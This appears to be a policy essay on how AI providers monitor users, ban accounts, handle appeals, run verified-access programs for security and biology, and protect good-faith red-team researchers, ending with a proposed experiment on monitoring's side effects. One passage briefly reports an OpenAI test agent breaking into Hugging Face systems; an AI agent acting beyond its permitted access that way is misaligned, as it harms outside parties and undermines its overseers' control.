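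Bans need a fuller explanation than refused requests, because a banned user can't reword the request and try again. Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024), in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, compared the policies of seven AI developers. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for how they enforced their rules, and only OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney seemed to have an appeals process. The exception is a suspected weapons-maker, who could use a detailed explanation to avoid detection next time, though a human reviewer could still consider his appeal.

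There is good evidence that appeals correct mistakes, since Anthropic restored 42,000 accounts in the first half of 2026. The idea that they also make people more honest is speculative, because perceived fairness explained very little about who reoffended on Twitter. Appeals can also leave people locked out when a company makes many mistakes at once. OpenAI listed a mass suspension on July 5, 2026, as resolved in its status updates, but someone replied in the company's forum thread *Banned for no reason, terrible support* that anyone still locked out probably needed an individual review.

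Published figures help outsiders judge enforcement. In the first half of 2025, Anthropic banned 690,000 accounts and upheld 1,000 of 35,000 appeals, or 2.9%. A year later, it upheld 10.6% of appeals. OpenAI's transparency page gives no comparable totals.

Even so, the number of mistaken bans in the first half of 2026 could be from 42,000 to about 1.2 million. Anthropic could narrow this range by having staff review 2,000 randomly chosen bans, whether or not the user appealed. If they found 60 mistakes, or 3%, the true rate would probably be between 2.3% and 3.7%, or about 260,000 to 430,000 accounts.

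Bénabou and Tirole's theory predicts that news of a large total, such as 11.4 million bans, would make misuse seem normal. Publishing the share of users who follow the rules might therefore do more to encourage honesty. This is speculative.

### Verified access for security and biology

Scrutiny should increase with the harm a request could cause. This is plausible because false accusations far outnumber true ones when a company searches all its users for a rare danger, and because people object less to control that isn't aimed at them personally. OpenAI and Anthropic already apply the idea to security and biology, where they refuse vetted users less often.

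Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) explains that the skills a security team needs to find and fix a weakness also help an attacker exploit it. Anthropic's generally available models therefore block most cybersecurity work, but approved professionals can apply for one of three levels of access. The table summarises the rules in the *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
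|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware | Authorised break-in tests, building attack tools | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids |
| Who can apply | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None, because the US government helps review each case |

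Individuals must show government photo identification and may have to take a live selfie. Members accept closer monitoring in exchange for fewer refusals. Anthropic stores their conversations unless their organisation has an exemption. By default, people review what Anthropic's software flags.

Under a similar scheme called Daybreak, OpenAI considers an applicant's identity, the risk, the intended use and how much the person could strengthen cybersecurity. Since September, individual members have had to log in with a hardware-backed passkey or return to standard access, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*. In biology, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced that eligible organisations worldwide could use its specialised model. OpenAI concedes in *Life Science Research Special Access Program*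 that its standard safeguards create "high friction" for some researchers doing beneficial work.

Verified access strengthens deterrence where the provider has relaxed its refusals. An anonymous user who loses an account can open another, but a security tester who has shown her passport may lose a tool she needs for her job. She also applied for verified access, so she has less reason to be insulted by the monitoring. This is plausible, but comparing verified users with others wouldn't test it, because the verified users volunteered.

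Verifying who a user is doesn't establish what they intend, so a scientist's credentials may justify fewer refusals but don't justify less monitoring. In September, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI*.

The schemes can also exclude skilled people who work alone. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research*, an August 2026 post by the security-research group disclose.io, asked AI companies to write down what "vetted" means so that people without an institution could qualify. Anthropic's October rules define the term in detail, but freelancers still can't get Red Team Access.

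Such people may turn to models that nobody monitors. The same post describes how staff at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, investigated a break-in by an OpenAI test agent in July. Commercial models refused to help, so the staff used a downloadable model on their own computers.

### Researchers who break the rules in good faith

Testing whether a chatbot can be made to misbehave may itself break the usage policy. Longpre and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney gave no warning or explanation when it repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its images plagiarised other work. Other researchers delayed their work or chose less sensitive topics. This evidence comes from informal discussions among people who did the research anyway, so it can't show how many others gave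 up.

Longpre and colleagues propose that companies promise not to sue or suspend researchers who act in good faith. Universities or nonprofits could vet researchers and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, companies could review suspensions openly and restore the accounts of researchers who followed the rules for responsible research.

Attackers could falsely claim to be researchers, so Longpre and colleagues propose judging people by what they did, such as whether they reported the flaw promptly and avoided other people's data. An attacker would struggle to produce that record after being caught. A company could also restore an account while continuing to refuse dangerous requests, so a false claim would gain the attacker little.

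Companies have made some progress. OpenAI widened its legal protection after seeing an early draft of the proposal. In January 2026 HackerOne (2026), which runs programmes that reward people for finding security flaws, launched a standard promise that companies can adopt, agreeing not to take legal action over good-faith AI research and to grant limited exemptions from their terms of service. But HackerOne announced no commitment to restore suspended accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic have generally kept tighter control of their own research programmes, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*. A clear way to regain access after a suspension would plausibly encourage more people to test these systems.

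### When monitoring ends

A company that stops monitoring people should tell them why and say that the rule still applies. This advice is speculative because it rests mainly on nine hospital units, where hand-washing fell below its pre-monitoring level after the monitoring badges were removed. Staff there may have concluded that the hospital no longer cared.

Providers can also withdraw monitoring gradually. When Anthropic relaxed its rule on storing business conversations, it kept the software that checks each request. An employer could likewise end blanket storage but continue occasional random checks. If it ended monitoring in a few randomly chosen departments first, it could see whether behaviour worsened before changing the rest.

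### Catastrophic misuse and private conversations

Some people think providers should monitor much more, because severe misuse does too much harm for providers to rely on users' consciences. They are largely right about severe misuse, since it hardly matters there if monitoring crowds out honesty, and the provider may get only one chance to notice. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) says the greater danger from AI in cyberattacks is that it lets attackers work faster and against more targets at every stage. A provider may miss this if it looks at one request at a time.

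This argument justifies searching conversations for a short list of severe harms, but not for fake reviews or homework. It also depends on how many serious cases providers find only because they store conversations, and providers' enforcement statistics don't include that number.

Other people think reading private conversations is wrong no matter what it deters, just as opening someone's letters is. No experiment could refute this view, because the wrong they see doesn't depend on whether the person finds out or behaves differently. The objection is especially strong for chatbots, because people confide in them and few have read the terms that permit the monitoring.

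The case for monitoring conversations depends largely on whether software that scans a conversation counts as reading it. If only human reading counts, OpenAI's scheme, in which staff see only a flag's category and severity, avoids most of the wrong of reading users' conversations. If scanning counts too, even that scheme is unacceptable, and a provider would have to rely on a model that refuses dangerous requests and reports nothing.

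A defender of privacy can accept that a provider should report a threat it happens to see, as a doctor might, and still object to searching every conversation for threats. But a provider that never looks will rarely learn of a threat. The case for looking is stronger for weapons and mass violence than for everyday misuse, where the provider gains much less by looking and should usually put privacy first.

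### One company's choice

Suppose a company gives its 1,000 staff a chatbot and forbids them to paste in client data. Staff send 20,000 prompts a day, and 200 of these (1%) break the rule. The company's one reviewer can read 200 prompts a day. The company can either log every prompt and have the reviewer read some at random, or have software flag suspicious prompts and store only those for the reviewer to sample.

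If the reviewer reads 200 of the 20,000 prompts at random, she will find about two breaches a day. Suppose instead that the software flags 80% of breaches and 2% of harmless prompts, which comes to 160 breaches and 396 harmless prompts. If she reads 200 of those 556 at random, she will find about 58 breaches. The chance that someone reads a prompt in which an employee has pasted client data then rises from 1% to 29%.

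The company could also keep a full log and run the software over it. It could then search old prompts after a leak and find breaches that the software first missed. But it would store about five million prompts a year, rather than about 139,000 flagged ones, and these would include questions about illnesses and difficult managers. A court could demand any of the stored prompts. Full logging may also drive more people to personal accounts.

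Sampling flagged prompts is the better choice for most companies. The arithmetic doesn't depend on how staff feel about it, and they will plausibly resent it less. The reviewer should spend ten of her 200 daily reads on prompts that the software did not flag. She would detect about three fewer breaches a day, but in a year she should find about five that the software missed. If she found 50, the company would know that the software was much worse than it had thought.

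Staff also need examples of what counts as client data, because freelancers often misread their clients' AI policies. The chatbot should warn people before they send something that looks confidential. The reviewer should not be the employee's manager, because Frey expected monitoring to do more harm in personal relationships. The employee should also have a chance to explain.

Full logging makes more sense for a small team with special access. OpenAI's biology terms already require a customer to name someone who oversees how its staff use that access, and Anthropic's conditions for security customers can include background checks and company-controlled devices.

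### An experiment that would reveal spillover

A provider could test its monitoring on a common, low-harm violation, such as writing fake product reviews, while leaving its safeguards against dangerous misuse unchanged. The first time an adult asks for help with a review, the provider would randomly assign the account to one of four groups.

| Group | What users see when they ask for help with a review |
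|---|---|
| Control | Nothing new |
| Rule | A reminder that reviews must come from real customers |
| Monitoring | The same reminder, plus a notice that software checks these requests and that repeated violations lead to a paused account |
| Explained monitoring | The same notice, plus the reason for the checks, who can see a flagged request and how to appeal |

Every statement would have to be true, so the provider would pause accounts only in the two groups with monitoring notices. It would count requests for fake reviews in all four groups for eight weeks. People who didn't know which group each request came from would check a sample with names removed, including requests the software had not flagged, to find users who had learned to disguise what they wanted. The provider would also count the people who stopped using the service and the honest requests for help with reviews, which would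 fall if the notices discouraged honest users.

A separate paid study would measure the unmonitored outcome. A university team would invite users from all four groups and promise that the provider would never see their individual answers. Each person would flip a coin in private and report the result, earning $5 for heads and nothing for tails. About half of an honest group would report heads. If 60% of the control group reported heads, about one in five of those who flipped tails would have lied.

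With about 4,100 people in each group, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 60% to 63% in the share reporting heads. At 63%, about 26% of those who flipped tails would have lied. If one invited user in 20 took part, the team would need to invite about 330,000 people. The coin payments would total about $50,000, which a large provider could easily afford.

The team would also ask participants what share of other users they think request fake reviews, and use a list experiment to estimate how many people had moved such requests to another chatbot. It would compare how many people accepted the invitation in each group, because annoyed users might refuse, which would make monitoring look less harmful than it was.

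The main comparison is between the rule group and the monitoring group. If the monitoring group asked for fewer fake reviews than the rule group but reported heads equally often, monitoring would have deterred misuse without making people less honest elsewhere. If it reported heads more often, that would be evidence of crowding out. If its members also thought more people asked for fake reviews, they had probably learned from the monitoring that cheating was common. If the harm appeared only when monitoring was not explained, the provider would know to explain its checks.

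After eight weeks, the provider would end the notices and pauses for a random half of each monitored group, tell those users they had ended, and repeat the coin flips two months later. If those users then asked for more fake reviews than the control group did and still reported heads more often, the monitoring would have done damage that continued after it ended.
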